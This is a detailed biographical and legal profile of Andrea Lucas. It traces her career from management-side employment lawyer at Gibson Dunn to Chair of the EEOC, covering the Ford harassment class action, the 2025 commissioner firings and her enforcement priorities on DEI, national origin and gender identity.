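# Andrea Lucas: from employment lawyer to Chair of the EEOC

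## Legal training, private practice and the 2020 appointment to the EEOC

Andrea R. Lucas is an American employment lawyer and the Chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US laws against workplace discrimination. For most of the 2010s she defended and advised employers at the law firm Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher. President Donald Trump nominated her to the Commission in March 2020, and the Senate confirmed her that September. Trump made her Chair in November 2025, a few months into a second term that runs to July 2030, according to her official EEOC biography, *Andrea R. Lucas, Chair*.

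### How the EEOC works

The agency's main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin and applies to employers with at least fifteen employees. The EEOC's reprint, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, includes the statute's rules for the Commission's membership. The Commission has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. The President nominates commissioners to five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them.

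Commissioners' terms end in different years. Each term belongs to the seat, so a person who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. The Senate confirmed three commissioners in one week of September 2020, and according to HR Dive (2020), their terms were to end in July of 2021, 2024 and 2025. A commissioner whose term has expired can stay for a limited time if no successor has arrived. A new President may therefore have to wait a year or more for a friendly majority.

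The President picks the Chair from among the sitting commissioners without a Senate vote. The Chair runs the agency's administration and appoints its staff. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2024), a law firm's guide to the agency's lawsuits, the Chair also controls how the budget is split between programs, although the full Commission votes on certain spending. On policy, the Chair has one vote, as every commissioner does. The EEOC's *The Commission* describes the commissioners as participating "equally" in developing and approving policy. A formal vote needs a quorum of three sitting members. A single commissioner can open an investigation by filing a charge, even if no worker has complained.

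A General Counsel, whom the President appoints separately for four years, conducts the agency's litigation, but the power to decide when to sue has shifted between the General Counsel and the commissioners. Constangy's *Is more EEOC litigation on the way?* summarizes an editorial by two Republican commissioners, who wrote that the commissioners originally voted on each lawsuit, then handed the decision to the General Counsel in 1995, and that the Republican majority of Trump's first term took it back. In January 2026, with Lucas as Chair, the Commission voted 2–1 to require its own approval for almost all lawsuits (EEOC, 2026). Another vote that month gave the Chair sole authority over the agenda of public meetings and over which matters the commissioners decide without a public meeting, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A Chair with a majority therefore controls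 most of what the agency does, while a Chair without one still has the staff, most of the budget and a public role in which to promote her views.

Most cases begin with a charge, a formal complaint of discrimination. A worker normally has 180 days from the incident to file one, or up to 300 days if they first go to a state or local agency with authority over the matter. The EEOC notifies the employer within ten days and investigates, and it may not make the charge public. If investigators find no reasonable cause to believe the charge, the agency dismisses it, and the worker has 90 days to sue on their own. If they find cause, the EEOC sends both sides a letter of determination and invites them to conciliation, an informal and confidential negotiation. If conciliation fails, the agency may sue a private employer, but it refers cases against state and local governments to the Justice Department.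 If it decides not to sue, it issues a right-to-sue notice, and the worker can take the case to federal court.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An example is a manager passing over a candidate because she is a woman.

An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice, such as a test or a background check, screens out one group more than another. The practice is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it is job related and consistent with business necessity, or refuses to adopt a suitable alternative.

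### Training and practice at Gibson Dunn

Lucas is from Strongsville, Ohio. She studied philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Pennsylvania, graduating magna cum laude, and earned her law degree in 2011 from the University of Virginia, where she was an articles editor of the *Virginia Law Review*. She told Bloomberg Law's *They've Got Next* (2020) that she had first thought of becoming a writer or a detective. She joined Gibson Dunn's Washington office in 2011, left to clerk for the federal trial court in the Eastern District of Virginia in 2012–13, and then returned to the firm. She was a senior associate there when the Senate confirmed her to the EEOC.

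In private practice, Lucas always represented management. She told Bloomberg Law that a substantial part of her work was compliance advice meant to prevent lawsuits. During the #MeToo years, she handled investigations at Fortune 500 companies and advised clients on preventing harassment. She also advised clients on how to increase workplace diversity, though she later pressed companies hard over their diversity programs. In 2020, she helped clients work out what the law required of them during the Covid-19 pandemic.

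Lucas worked closely on litigation with Eugene Scalia, a Gibson Dunn partner who left the firm in 2019 and became Secretary of Labor. Bloomberg Law called Scalia one of her closest mentors. Together they represented Ford Motor Company in several cases, including two class actions over harassment, race discrimination and retaliation.

### The Ford harassment case

The best documented of these cases is *Van v. Ford Motor Company*, which a group of women filed in Chicago in November 2014. The case eventually had more than 30 named plaintiffs, who were current or former workers at Ford's assembly and stamping plants in the Chicago area. They wanted to sue on behalf of every woman employed at either plant since February 2012.

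The judge, Robert M. Dow Jr., set out their allegations in *Van et al v. Ford Motor Company* (2018), a federal district court opinion. The women described pornography in lockers and common areas, groping, attempted rape and, in one account, rape by a human resources manager. They also alleged that Ford did little about it and that supervisors had asked women to drop complaints in exchange for a transfer away from the harasser. One man who had bitten two women received no punishment for the first incident and "coaching and counseling" for the second. None of this had been tested at trial, and Dow wrote about what the allegations would show if the women proved them.

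Women at the plants had sued over the same kind of conduct in the 1990s. Ford then signed a conciliation agreement with the EEOC that created a $7.5 million fund and three years of monitoring, and a separate class settlement added $9 million. According to the new plaintiffs, Ford's commitment ended when the monitoring did. In August 2017, while the new lawsuit was under way, Ford and the EEOC signed a second agreement, with independent monitors and a fund of between $7.75 million and $10.125 million.

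Lucas's part in the case concerned class certification, the step at which a judge decides whether a few named plaintiffs may sue for a whole group. The plaintiffs carry the burden of proof. Under the federal rules they must show that:

- the group is too large for everyone to join individually;
- its members share common questions of law or fact;
- the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the rest;
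- the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent the group adequately.

When a class mainly seeks money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be the better way to resolve the dispute.

Harassment claims are poorly suited to class actions because they depend partly on each worker's own perception. To win one under Title VII, a worker must show that a reasonable person would have found the workplace hostile and that she herself did. Ford's lawyers collected statements from at least a dozen women in the proposed class who said they had never experienced or witnessed harassment, and from another dozen who said they had seen at most an isolated incident and were satisfied with how it ended. They also pointed out that the plaintiffs' proposed class included women whom other women accused of taking part in the harassment.

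Dow first refused certification in September 2018, on a narrower ground. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer had served as class counsel only once before, in the 1990s Ford case, and had received a 30-day suspension for misleading the court about fees in that case. Dow let the women try again and listed his other doubts for them to answer.

In the same opinion, Dow denied a motion in which Ford argued that its 2017 agreement with the EEOC already gave the women "virtually all the relief" they wanted, so no class was needed. The agreement covered 3,477 women and African American employees and capped the fund at $10.125 million, or about $2,900 each if all of them had claimed. Dow noted that the promised training would last only as long as the monitoring.

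The second attempt failed on August 22, 2019, when Dow denied certification and excluded the testimony of the plaintiffs' expert, Louise Fitzgerald, according to the docket entry for *Van et al v. Ford Motor Company* (2019). The New York Times' *Ford Workers Who Sued Over Sexual Harassment Face Setback* (2019) reported that he found the women's experiences too different to treat as one case. The women could still sue Ford individually. By the time of the ruling, 835 workers had received checks from the EEOC settlement, averaging at most about $12,000.

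The ruling hurt the women on that last point. A certified class combines its members' claims, spreads the cost of lawyers and experts, and gives the company a strong reason to settle with the whole group. A different judge had certified a class at the same two plants in October 1999 and approved a $12 million settlement, including fees, ten months later, according to Zhang's (2011) summary of that case for a litigation archive. After August 2019, Ford could deal with the women separately. By November 2020, it had reached agreements with two more of them, according to Law360's case page, *Van et al v. Ford Motor Company* (2014).

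Others continued individually, and at least one, Helen Allen, ended up representing herself against Ford. Allen, a pipefitter at the assembly plant, had been one of the original plaintiffs, but the court split her claims off after the second denial. In *Allen v. Ford Motor Company* (2023), a different judge ruled for the company without a trial. Allen had filed 44 exhibits running to 1,050 pages but had not tied them to the facts she disputed, so the judge treated Ford's version of those facts as admitted. It would be wrong to read too much into this one case, because Allen's allegations were much milder than the worst in the group and much of her evidence was hearsay. A lawyer would have avoided the filing errors but might still have lost.

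The 2019 ruling was in line with other federal decisions. The Supreme Court had tightened the standard for class actions in 2011, in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. In March 2021, in a similar case, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois broke up a class of 2,000 women who alleged harassment by inmates at the Cook County Jail. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Seventh Circuit Decertifies Class Alleging Epidemic of Sexual Harassment* explains that the court did so because the women's working environments differed too much. Lucas and her colleagues had won in 2019 on the same argument.

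### Nomination and confirmation

Trump nominated Lucas on March 16, 2020, less than nine years after she finished law school. Bloomberg Law reported that the choice surprised some lawyers in the field. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, made the main objection in a June 1 letter to the Senate committee that handles labor nominations. In the letter, *Nomination of Andrea Lucas to the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2020), the Center called her professional background "scant". It wrote that, apart from her clerkship, she had only represented corporations. She had never worked for employees or an enforcement agency, or held any other public post, and the Center argued that the EEOC needed leaders who would put workers first.

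The Center gave two examples, the Ford case and Lucas's work for Cablevision. She had helped Cablevision win the dismissal of several unfair labor practice charges, although the judge still found that the company had broken labor law by threatening to have an employee arrested and by polling workers about their union.

Nobody seriously disputed the facts of Lucas's résumé, but her supporters drew a different conclusion from them. Some told Bloomberg Law that winning complex cases so early in her career would serve her well on the Commission. The HR Policy Association's *Republican and Democratic Nominees Confirmed* (2020) stressed her practical experience. In Associated Builders and Contractors' *Senate Confirms Two Republican, One Democratic EEOC Members*, a vice president of the builders' trade group said that she and a fellow nominee would respect the rights of both workers and employers.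 Both groups represent employers, so their approval was unsurprising. Lucas said that her advisory work would give her "valuable perspective into both employees' and employers' interests".

That answer has some merit. The EEOC has to attempt conciliation before it can sue, and a commissioner who has worked with companies as they decided what to concede knows things that a career plaintiffs' lawyer may not. But the answer doesn't resolve the Center's main worry, because advising an employer about its workers' interests is very different from representing those workers. Still, the Center had no direct evidence of how Lucas would use the office. Its letter cited her clients but quoted nothing she had said about the law, and a lawyer's clients are a poor guide to her opinions. The Center asked senators to investigate her record and views before they voted.

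The Senate confirmed Lucas in 2020 without a hearing. The National Women's Law Center (2025) and dozens of allied groups raised this again when she sought a second term.

On September 22, 2020, the Senate voted 49 to 44 to end debate on Lucas's nomination shortly before the lunch recess, and confirmed her by the same margin that afternoon (Congressional Record, 2020). Every vote in favor came from a Republican, no Republican voted against her, and seven senators were absent. Party loyalty explains most of this, though perhaps not all. Three Democrats who had opposed Lucas (Doug Jones, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema) voted the same day to end debate on Keith Sonderling, the other Republican nominee.

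She took the oath on October 19, 2020, for a term ending on July 1, 2025. Janet Dhillon, then the Chair, welcomed her in a statement from the EEOC (2020) and highlighted her experience of helping employers comply with discrimination law, the same experience the Center had held against her.

### The party balance during her first term

Lucas joined Dhillon and Sonderling in a three-seat Republican majority, while the Democrats Charlotte Burrows and Jocelyn Samuels held the other two seats. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Gives EEOC First Full Leadership Panel Under Trump* (2020) reported that all five seats were filled for the first time in Trump's presidency. NT Lakis' *U.S. Senate Confirms Three New EEOC Commissioners* expected the 3–2 split to last until at least 2022 unless a commissioner resigned.

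The commission's Republican majority outlasted the Trump administration, which had created it. President Joe Biden made Burrows the Chair in January 2021, but the three Republican commissioners kept their seats. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, their majority prevented the Democrats from fully controlling the agency. For almost two years, Burrows ran the staff, but Lucas and her two Republican colleagues could outvote her on policy.

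Dhillon's term expired in July 2022 and she left that November. The Commission was then tied 2–2 until July 2023, when the Senate confirmed Biden's nominee for the seat, the plaintiffs' lawyer Kalpana Kotagal, giving the Democrats a 3–2 majority. Lucas was now in the minority for the first time, and in April 2024 she published dissents from two major decisions by the majority. After Sonderling left in August 2024, Lucas was the only Republican on the Commission, with three Democrats, for the last months of the Biden administration.

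## Acting Chair, a second term and designation as Chair

Trump made Lucas Acting Chair on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to the White House. She ran the agency's staff, but the three Democratic commissioners could still outvote her on policy. In a press release the next day (EEOC, 2025), she promised to restore "evenhanded enforcement" and said her priorities would be consistent with the President's executive orders.

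### The firings and the loss of the quorum

Late on January 27, Trump fired Burrows and Samuels, a move that Fortune (2025) called unprecedented. He had appointed Samuels during his first term and reappointed Burrows in 2019. Samuels's term would have run until July 2026 and Burrows's until July 2028, according to Paretti's article for the law firm Littler, *Trump Fires EEOC Commissioners, General Counsel, Depriving Agency of Quorum*. Trump also fired the General Counsel, Karla Gilbride.

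Democratic members of Congress demanded that President Trump reinstate both commissioners. In a letter published by Representative Stansbury, they wrote that no President in the EEOC's 60-year history had removed a commissioner before the end of their term. They relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress protect members of some independent commissions from dismissal without cause. According to NT Lakis, the Justice Department took the view that the President could remove EEOC commissioners because the agency's power was mainly executive.

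The firings left only Lucas and the Democrat Kalpana Kotagal, one member short of a quorum. If Trump had fired only one Democrat, the commission would have kept its quorum, but the other two Democrats could still have outvoted Lucas. Firing two ended the Democratic majority, but without a quorum Lucas could not repeal anything that majority had adopted.

Much of the agency's work continued. The EEOC said in an FAQ that it could still accept, investigate and resolve charges, issue subpoenas and give workers notice of their right to sue. In December 2024, the commissioners had arranged for other officials to approve contracts and rule on employers' challenges to subpoenas if the quorum lapsed. A 2021 commission resolution also allowed the General Counsel to file some lawsuits after giving the commissioners five days' notice. In practice, these were uncontroversial, inexpensive cases without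 a systemic claim, according to Ogletree Deakins.

Without a quorum, however, the agency could not issue regulations, adopt new policies or rescind guidance that the commissioners had voted on. It also had limited power to bring the largest cases, such as those alleging a company-wide pattern of discrimination, and those that raised unsettled questions of law.

Lucas acknowledged these limits on January 28. Littler reported that she named three documents she opposed but could not withdraw alone: the 2024 guidance on workplace harassment, the agency's strategic plan and its strategic enforcement plan. The Commission had adopted each by a 3–2 vote. In May 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the harassment guidance's passages on gender identity, and the EEOC marked them as void on its website.

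The lack of a quorum restrained Lucas less than it would have restrained a Chair who wanted to expand the agency's work. She needed votes to write new rules but not to ask courts to dismiss existing lawsuits, which she did in several cases that the EEOC had brought for transgender workers. Paretti later judged, in *What to Expect Now that EEOC Has a Quorum*, that she had used the agency's full authority during those months to advance her agenda.

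### Renomination

With Lucas's first term due to end that summer, Trump renominated her on March 24, according to the EEOC's *Andrea R. Lucas Designated Chair of the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2025). *Andrea Lucas confirmed as Chair of EEOC*, from the think tank EPI, dates the nomination to March 25.

The Senate voted on Lucas's seat as a commissioner, and only the President could make her Chair. EPI's headline gets this wrong, as do HR Dive, which described her as a nominee for chair, and the CHRO Association, an employers' group, which called her hearing a step toward becoming permanent chair. Her written testimony, *Statement of Andrea R. Lucas*, correctly describes her as "Nominee for Reappointment as Member".

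The two decisions were still connected, because if the Senate had rejected Lucas, she would eventually have had to leave the Commission and could no longer have led it. But confirmation did not guarantee her the leadership, since Trump could have given it to another commissioner at any time.

In her testimony, Lucas said she hoped to follow the example of Clarence Thomas, who chaired the EEOC in the 1980s before joining the Supreme Court. She credited him with making the agency more efficient and putting individual rights ahead of group identity. She also said that Trump's executive orders had given the EEOC its "most ambitious civil rights agenda in decades".

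### The dispute over independence

At the Senate committee's hearing on June 18, Democrats repeatedly asked Lucas whether the EEOC was independent of the President. Senator Patty Murray of Washington confronted her with a post from March 2021, when President Biden had just fired Sharon Gustafson, the Trump-appointed EEOC General Counsel, who had refused to resign. Lucas had objected to the White House's action "against our independent agency" and called it a break from "long-established norms respected by presidents of both parties", according to The Hill's *Biden fires Trump-appointed lawyer who refused to resign*.

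"I was wrong at that time," Lucas told Murray. She gave two legal reasons. She said the Justice Department and the EEOC's own legal office had treated the Commission as an executive branch agency since the 1970s, which she had not known in 2021. She also argued that the EEOC could constitutionally enforce laws such as the Age Discrimination in Employment Act only if it belonged to the executive branch.

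Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked whether the White House could tell the Commission to dismiss a case or decide it in a particular way. Lucas said she could not discuss whether Trump had done so. She said she would obey a lawful directive and was confident that any directive from him would be lawful. She considered it "entirely appropriate" for the President to direct the agency's enforcement within the law.

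Kim objected that the EEOC's credibility depends on a reputation for fairness, which it would lose if people thought its decisions followed "political whim". Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Question EEOC Acting Chair on Trump's Agency Influence* (2025) also reported an exchange about a dropped lawsuit in which the EEOC had represented a transgender farm worker who alleged groping and other sexual harassment. Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked whether Lucas thought such treatment was appropriate. Lucas replied that the only question before her was whether she could comply with her authority under the law and with the President's directives.

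Lucas had a good case on the President's power to fire commissioners. Title VII has no clause protecting them from removal, unlike the statutes behind many other commissions. Her explanation of the 2021 post is less convincing. An agency can belong to the executive branch and still, by custom, decide for itself whom to investigate and sue. Lucas had appealed to custom in the post, and legal opinions about the EEOC's status don't show that the custom never existed or wasn't worth keeping. A defender could reply that Biden broke it first by firing Gustafson, and that Republicans had no reason to keep observing it alone. That is a reasonable political argument, but Lucas gave a different one.

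Some employers' representatives were uneasy too. The CHRO Association concluded that her remarks "erase any remaining pretense" that the EEOC would be non-partisan and free from White House pressure. The association expected the agency to scrutinize companies' DEI programs closely.

### Confirmation, a new quorum and the title of Chair

The Senate confirmed Lucas on July 31, 2025, by 52 votes to 45, with Democrats unanimously opposed. Her first term had expired thirty days earlier, and she had stayed in office. Her new term runs to July 1, 2030.

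In a statement on her vote against Lucas, Senator Patty Murray again raised the dismissed discrimination cases, protections for pregnant workers and the firings of Burrows and Samuels. The National Partnership for Women & Families predicted in *Andrea Lucas Puts Her Political Agenda Before the Rights of Workers* (2025) that Lucas would continue to undermine the agency's mission.

The vote gave Lucas five more years but no additional power, since she and Kotagal were still the only commissioners. In May, Trump had nominated Brittany Panuccio, a federal prosecutor from Florida. The Senate confirmed her on October 7 by 51 votes to 47, according to Teachout (2025), in *EEOC Quorum Restored*. Once she took her seat, the Commission had three members and a 2–1 Republican majority. In a post that Jackson Lewis quoted, Lucas wrote that the agency could now fully deliver "the most significant civil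 rights agenda in a generation".

Trump designated Lucas as Chair on November 5, according to Holland & Knight (2025), and the EEOC announced it the next day. The new title changed little in practice, because an Acting Chair already has a Chair's control over administration. Panuccio's arrival mattered much more, because her vote allowed Lucas to pass measures that Kotagal opposed.

She soon used the majority to act on the documents she had been unable to change in January 2025. The Commission rescinded the harassment guidance in January 2026 and replaced the strategic enforcement plan with a new National Enforcement Plan that June. In a letter that month, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats complained that the public had no chance to comment on the new plan and asked the committee's Republican chairman to call Lucas to testify. They also cited a New York Times report alleging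 that she regularly updated the White House on cases. If accurate, the report would show that the close relationship she had defended at her hearing extended to individual cases.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on removals

Samuels sued over her firing on April 9, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Democratic EEOC Commissioner Samuels Sues Trump Over Firing* (2025) reported. Her lawyers argued that Congress had not let the President remove commissioners at will, and that *Humphrey's Executor* made such limits on removal constitutional for an agency whose work resembled that of a court or legislature. The Justice Department answered that Title VII allowed her removal, and called part of her case a "Hail Mary pass", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Seeks to Toss Suit From Fired Democratic EEOC Commissioner* (2025). In October, Judge Tanya Chutkan paused the lawsuit until the Supreme Court decided a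 similar case, Bloomberg Law's *Fired EEOC Member's Lawsuit Paused Until Supreme Court Rules* (2025) reported.

That case was *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump had fired. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so officials who use that power must answer to the President, who must be able to remove them at will. It concluded that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases internally and sues in federal court.

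Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, both raised a difficulty for the decision's defenders, which is that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known the President would control them.

The Court ruled only on the FTC and did not decide whether Trump had lawfully fired Samuels. But its reasoning fits the EEOC well, since the EEOC also sues private companies in federal court. Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned courts and the Federal Reserve as possible exceptions, but not agencies like the EEOC, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Samuels was also in a weaker position than the FTC commissioner, whose agency's statute explicitly protected her.

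Chutkan gave Samuels until July 16 to explain why the ruling did not end her case, according to Constangy's *"Fired" EEOC Commissioner drops lawsuit after Slaughter decision*. Samuels dropped the case on July 6, saying that the decision left her "without a viable path forward", HR Dive reported. Burrows never sued. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, welcomed the outcome in *ADF applauds end of lawsuit challenging president's authority to fire EEOC officials* (2026).

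The ruling largely vindicated Lucas's view of the President's legal power, but it made her position less secure. Trump's presidency ends in January 2029, almost a year and a half before her term does. His successor could replace her as Chair and probably remove her from the Commission.

### The Zandi nomination and the next Senate

In November 2026, the Commission still had three members: Lucas, Panuccio and Kotagal. On November 9, Trump nominated Matt Zandi, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, to Samuels's former seat, for a term ending July 1, 2031. Burrows's former seat had no nominee, according to *Trump nominates Justice Department official to an EEOC seat* (Olson, 2026).

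Senator Baldwin objected that Presidents customarily pair nominees from the two parties, and that Zandi would be the third Republican in a row without a Democrat alongside. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, praised the EEOC under the Trump administration for its "even-handed enforcement". Zandi appeared before the Senate committee on December 2. Senator Patty Murray asked him whether the law on pregnant workers covered fertility treatment, breastfeeding and recovery from an abortion, and he declined to answer because the Justice Department was handling litigation on the subject, according to Murray's *EEOC Nominee Refuses to Say if Women Can be Fired for IUDs* (2026).

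After that hearing, the full Senate had about a month to vote before Democrats take the majority in January 2027. Leading Democratic senators have vowed not to confirm any of Trump's EEOC nominees, in protest at the 2025 firings. Law360's *EEOC Pick Faces Time Crunch As Shift In Congress Looms* reported that experts expected confirmation to be difficult.

Lucas already has a majority but needs Kotagal for a quorum. Kotagal's term expires in 2027, and the Commission will lose its quorum when she leaves unless Zandi or another new member has joined. With Zandi, the Republicans would have three members and could vote without any Democrat. Law360's *Trump Taps DOJ Lawyer To Serve On EEOC* calculated that this majority could last until at least 2029.

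Lucas would then be back where she was for most of 2025, in charge of the staff but unable to change policy. She might have less freedom to sue employers than she had then, because the Commission decided in January 2026 that it must approve almost all lawsuits. The commissioners could guard against this by delegating the power to approve lawsuits while they still have a quorum, as their predecessors did with subpoena disputes in December 2024.

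## Her stated enforcement priorities and the actions taken on them

Lucas published her priorities on January 21, 2025, in the EEOC press release about her appointment as Acting Chair. She listed five:

- "rooting out unlawful DEI-motivated race and sex discrimination", meaning discrimination that results from employers' diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs;
- stopping employers from discriminating against Americans because of their national origin;
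- defending "the biological and binary reality of sex", and with it women's access to single-sex facilities at work;
- acting against religious discrimination and harassment, antisemitism included;
- "remedying other areas of recent under-enforcement".

Most of the priorities on the list reflect Lucas's view that civil rights laws protect individuals, whatever group they belong to. In the statement, she rejected "the twin lies of identity politics", meaning the ideas that justice is measured by group outcomes and that civil rights exist only to remedy harm to certain groups. She also claimed that the agency had recently "remained silent" about widespread, overt discrimination. Her critics mostly agree that Title VII protects everyone, but they doubt that the workers she has in mind were the ones going without help.

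### Diversity programs and white workers

On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Reuters published an article by Lucas the same day. Its title, according to her EEOC biography, was a call for companies "to take a hard look at their corporate diversity programs". She returned to the subject at a Federalist Society event that October and at a New York University conference in May 2024.

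The ruling concerned universities, but Lucas's case against corporate programs doesn't depend on it, since Title VII separately forbids employers to treat anyone worse because of race or sex. In a later letter on DEI, which Michigan Public (2026) quoted, she wrote that the only lawful way to end such discrimination "is to stop discriminating on the basis of race or sex".

That principle is easy to apply in cases such as a job reserved for one race. It is harder to apply when a company sets a hiring goal and leaves managers to decide how to meet it, because a goal harms an individual only if someone acts on it when choosing between candidates.

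Lucas started an investigation of Nike in 2024, when Democrats controlled the Commission. The EEOC is examining whether the company's hiring goals and career development practices disadvantage white people. In another case, a Planned Parenthood affiliate has already agreed to pay $500,000 to settle charges of harassment and discrimination against white people.

In March 2025, Lucas wrote to 20 law firms asking for detailed information about their DEI practices. The EEOC named the firms in a press release and invited people to report them anonymously, according to Seyfarth. In April, it announced settlements with four of the firms.

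Critics objected to the procedure as well as the aim. *Opposition to the Confirmation of Andrea Lucas* (2025), by the National Women's Law Center and its allies, argues that Lucas had no authority to demand the information and that there was nothing to "settle" because the letters were not charges. It also points out that the agreements came immediately after the firms had promised the White House millions of dollars in free legal work for causes the President favored. The objection to the procedure is serious even for someone who shares Lucas's view of DEI, because she could have filed confidential charges instead. By publishing the letters, she put pressure on the firms before any investigator had found cause to believe they had broken the law.

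Her best-known appeal came on December 17, 2025, in a video on LinkedIn and X. She addressed white men who had faced discrimination at work because of their race or sex, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Chair Invites White Men to File Job Discrimination Charges* (2025). She told them they might be able to recover money and should contact the EEOC as soon as possible. She added that the agency was committed to eliminating all race and sex discrimination.

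An employment lawyer writing on the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2025) accepted that Title VII had always covered white men but thought Lucas had forgotten that Congress passed it because employers had systematically shut Black people and women out of jobs. In a letter published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026), Representative Bobby Scott, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why Lucas was giving priority to complaints of discrimination against white workers while requesting less money and fewer staff. The EEOC receives relatively few such complaints, according to its own data, and had 1,924 employees in September 2025, compared with nearly 3,400 in 1980.

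Lucas answered this kind of criticism in an interview for the Daily Citizen's *Andrea Lucas Leads the EEOC*, a sympathetic profile from the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family. "Our doors are open for everyone," she said. She argued that for decades people had presumed the civil rights laws were only for minority workers, so groups such as white men needed to be told that the laws protect them too.

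If she is right about that presumption, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that white men rarely face discrimination, but it isn't evidence that they often do. After the video appeared, researchers at the University of Massachusetts went back to charges from 2012 to 2016. FOX 41 Yakima's *White men file workplace discrimination claims* reported that they concluded white men do file charges but are less likely than other groups to face inequity at work.

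The Supreme Court had strengthened Lucas's legal position in June 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over in favor of gay colleagues. Some federal courts required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence, early in a case, that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the ban on disparate treatment "draws no distinctions between majority-group plaintiffs and minority-group plaintiffs".

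*Ames* therefore confirmed that the same standard applies to everyone. The Court did not rule any DEI program unlawful, and a white man who sues must still prove that his employer treated him worse because of his race or sex. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Seek White Men for Hard-to-Prove Job Bias Cases* fairly describes such cases as hard to prove.

### Bias against American workers

Lucas argues that American is a national origin, so an employer who prefers foreign workers to Americans can violate Title VII just as one who refuses to hire Mexicans can. The agency's new enforcement plan covers employers who prefer guest-worker visa holders or encourage them to apply, according to CalChamber's *EEOC Releases New Five-Year National Enforcement Plan*.

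She seems to have come late to the subject of anti-American bias. Her official list of selected speeches, articles and statements from 2022 to 2024 includes several titles on DEI, sex and antisemitism but none on national origin. She moved quickly as Acting Chair, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that two lawsuits the EEOC filed in fiscal 2025 concerned anti-American bias. In September 2026, she posted a video asking workers to report such bias, as she had done for white men, according to Law360's *EEOC Chair Urges Workers To Report Anti-American Bias*.

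Critics object to the agency's emphasis on these cases, though few would dispute that the law covers them. Law360's *What To Know As EEOC Drills Down On Anti-American Bias* called the focus a major break from the agency's historical approach and cited some attorneys who said the agency overstates how common the problem is. Lucas's general reply, that the agency had overlooked whole kinds of discrimination, applies here too. But two lawsuits in a year are too few to show whether she or the attorneys are right.

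### Sex, gender identity and pregnancy

In a January 28, 2025 statement quoted by SHRM, a human resources association, Lucas argued that employers may provide single-sex bathrooms and similar facilities without discriminating, because each sex has its own privacy interests and women have additional safety interests. Her position is complicated by *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII's ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender workers. Lucas said the Court had expressly left aside "bathrooms, locker rooms, or anything else of the kind".

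Lucas dissented on April 29, 2024, when the EEOC's Democratic majority adopted its guidance on workplace harassment. Under the guidance, harassment could include keeping a transgender worker out of the bathroom that matched their gender identity, or repeatedly and intentionally using the wrong name or pronoun. Lucas said this effectively abolished single-sex facilities and intruded on other employees' freedom of speech and belief.

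The majority responded in the guidance itself that the EEOC has to investigate every charge it receives under Title VII, so it must sometimes take a position before the Supreme Court has settled a question. Both sides agreed that *Bostock* had left the question of bathroom access undecided, but they disagreed about what the EEOC should do in the meantime. The Texas judge who struck down the gender identity passages in May 2025 sided against the majority.

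Lucas's argument about bathrooms and pronouns doesn't explain everything she has done about transgender workers. *Bostock* was about employers who fired people, and some of the lawsuits the EEOC dropped in 2025 alleged serious harassment. HR Dive reported that the agency filed no new gender identity cases after the change of administration and also dropped pending investigations. The National Women's Law Center called this an abdication of the EEOC's legal duty. In one of the dropped cases, the ACLU Fund of Michigan took over on behalf of two of the employees who had reported harassment, and the parties agreed to end the case in August 2025, according to Seyfarth.

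FreeState Justice, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group, sued Lucas and the agency for refusing to enforce the law for transgender workers. According to HR Dive, the EEOC argued that courts cannot second-guess how it divides its resources among charges. It cited *Cross v. EEOC*, in which a judge held that Title VII's instruction that the agency "shall make an investigation" does not let courts review its enforcement choices. That may be a good defense in court, but it concerns only who may review the policy, not whether the policy is consistent with *Bostock*. Transgender workers can still sue employers on their own, as Littler's *EEOC Acting Chair Issues Statement on Gender Identity* noted, and more than half the states have their own protections.

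The Commission rescinded the whole harassment guidance on January 22, 2026. Scott objected that the public had no chance to comment on the repeal, although it had submitted more than 38,000 comments before the guidance was adopted in 2024. The guidance covered harassment of every protected group and gave 70 examples. Because the court had already voided the passages on gender identity that Lucas most opposed, the vote mainly removed the rest. Employers' legal duties stayed the same, but employers and workers lost the agency's explanation of those duties.

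Lucas's other dissent, on April 3, 2024, concerned the rule implementing the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions. She supported parts of the rule but thought the majority had stretched the law to cover the female reproductive system in general. The National Women's Law Center saw her vote as an attempt to limit accommodations and block an important resource for workers.

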